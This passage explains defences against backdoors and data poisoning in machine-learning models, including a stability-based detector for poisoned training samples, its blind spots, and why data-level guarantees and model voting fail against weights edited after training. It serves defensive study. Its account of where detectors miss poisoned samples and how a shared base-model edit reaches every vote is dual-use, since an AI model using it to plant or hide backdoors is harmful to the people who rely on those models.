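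The method averages the largest change in any class's probability. As in STRIP, an unusually stable prediction suggests a trigger, so the method flags samples with very low values. It uses samples known to be clean to set the threshold and limit the rate of false alarms. Lin and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, the method always detects a poisoned sample.

The method is meant for datasets in which some classes are much larger than others, where older detectors often fail. On MNIST, one older detector found 61.8% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. False alarms matter less here than when screening finished models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a defender with 50,000 samples would discard about 500 clean ones, too few to harm most training runs.

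The method would probably not catch a single poisoned sample. It assumes that the preliminary model has already learned the trigger and that its prediction for a poisoned sample is unusually stable. In the linear theorem, training stops raising the poisoned sample's score once it reaches 1. In a linear model, noise shifts every sample's score by a similar amount, so clean samples with higher scores would look more stable than the poisoned one.

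### Why these defences don't stop weight edits

These guarantees all cover only how training uses its data, so they don't protect against someone who edits the weights afterwards. Differential privacy, for example, compares training with and without a particular sample. If an attacker edits the resulting model in both cases, the backdoor appears either way, so the probability $p$ is already close to 100%. The bound still holds, but it gives no protection.

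Voting among separate models is slightly harder to subvert, because editing one of 100 models changes only one vote. But an attacker who can write to one model's file can probably write to the others. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models also start from the same base model, so a single edit to it before fine-tuning could affect every vote. Lin and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors planted by manipulating the model. Cleaning the training data can't remove these backdoors, so the defender still has to inspect the finished weights or compare them with a trusted copy.
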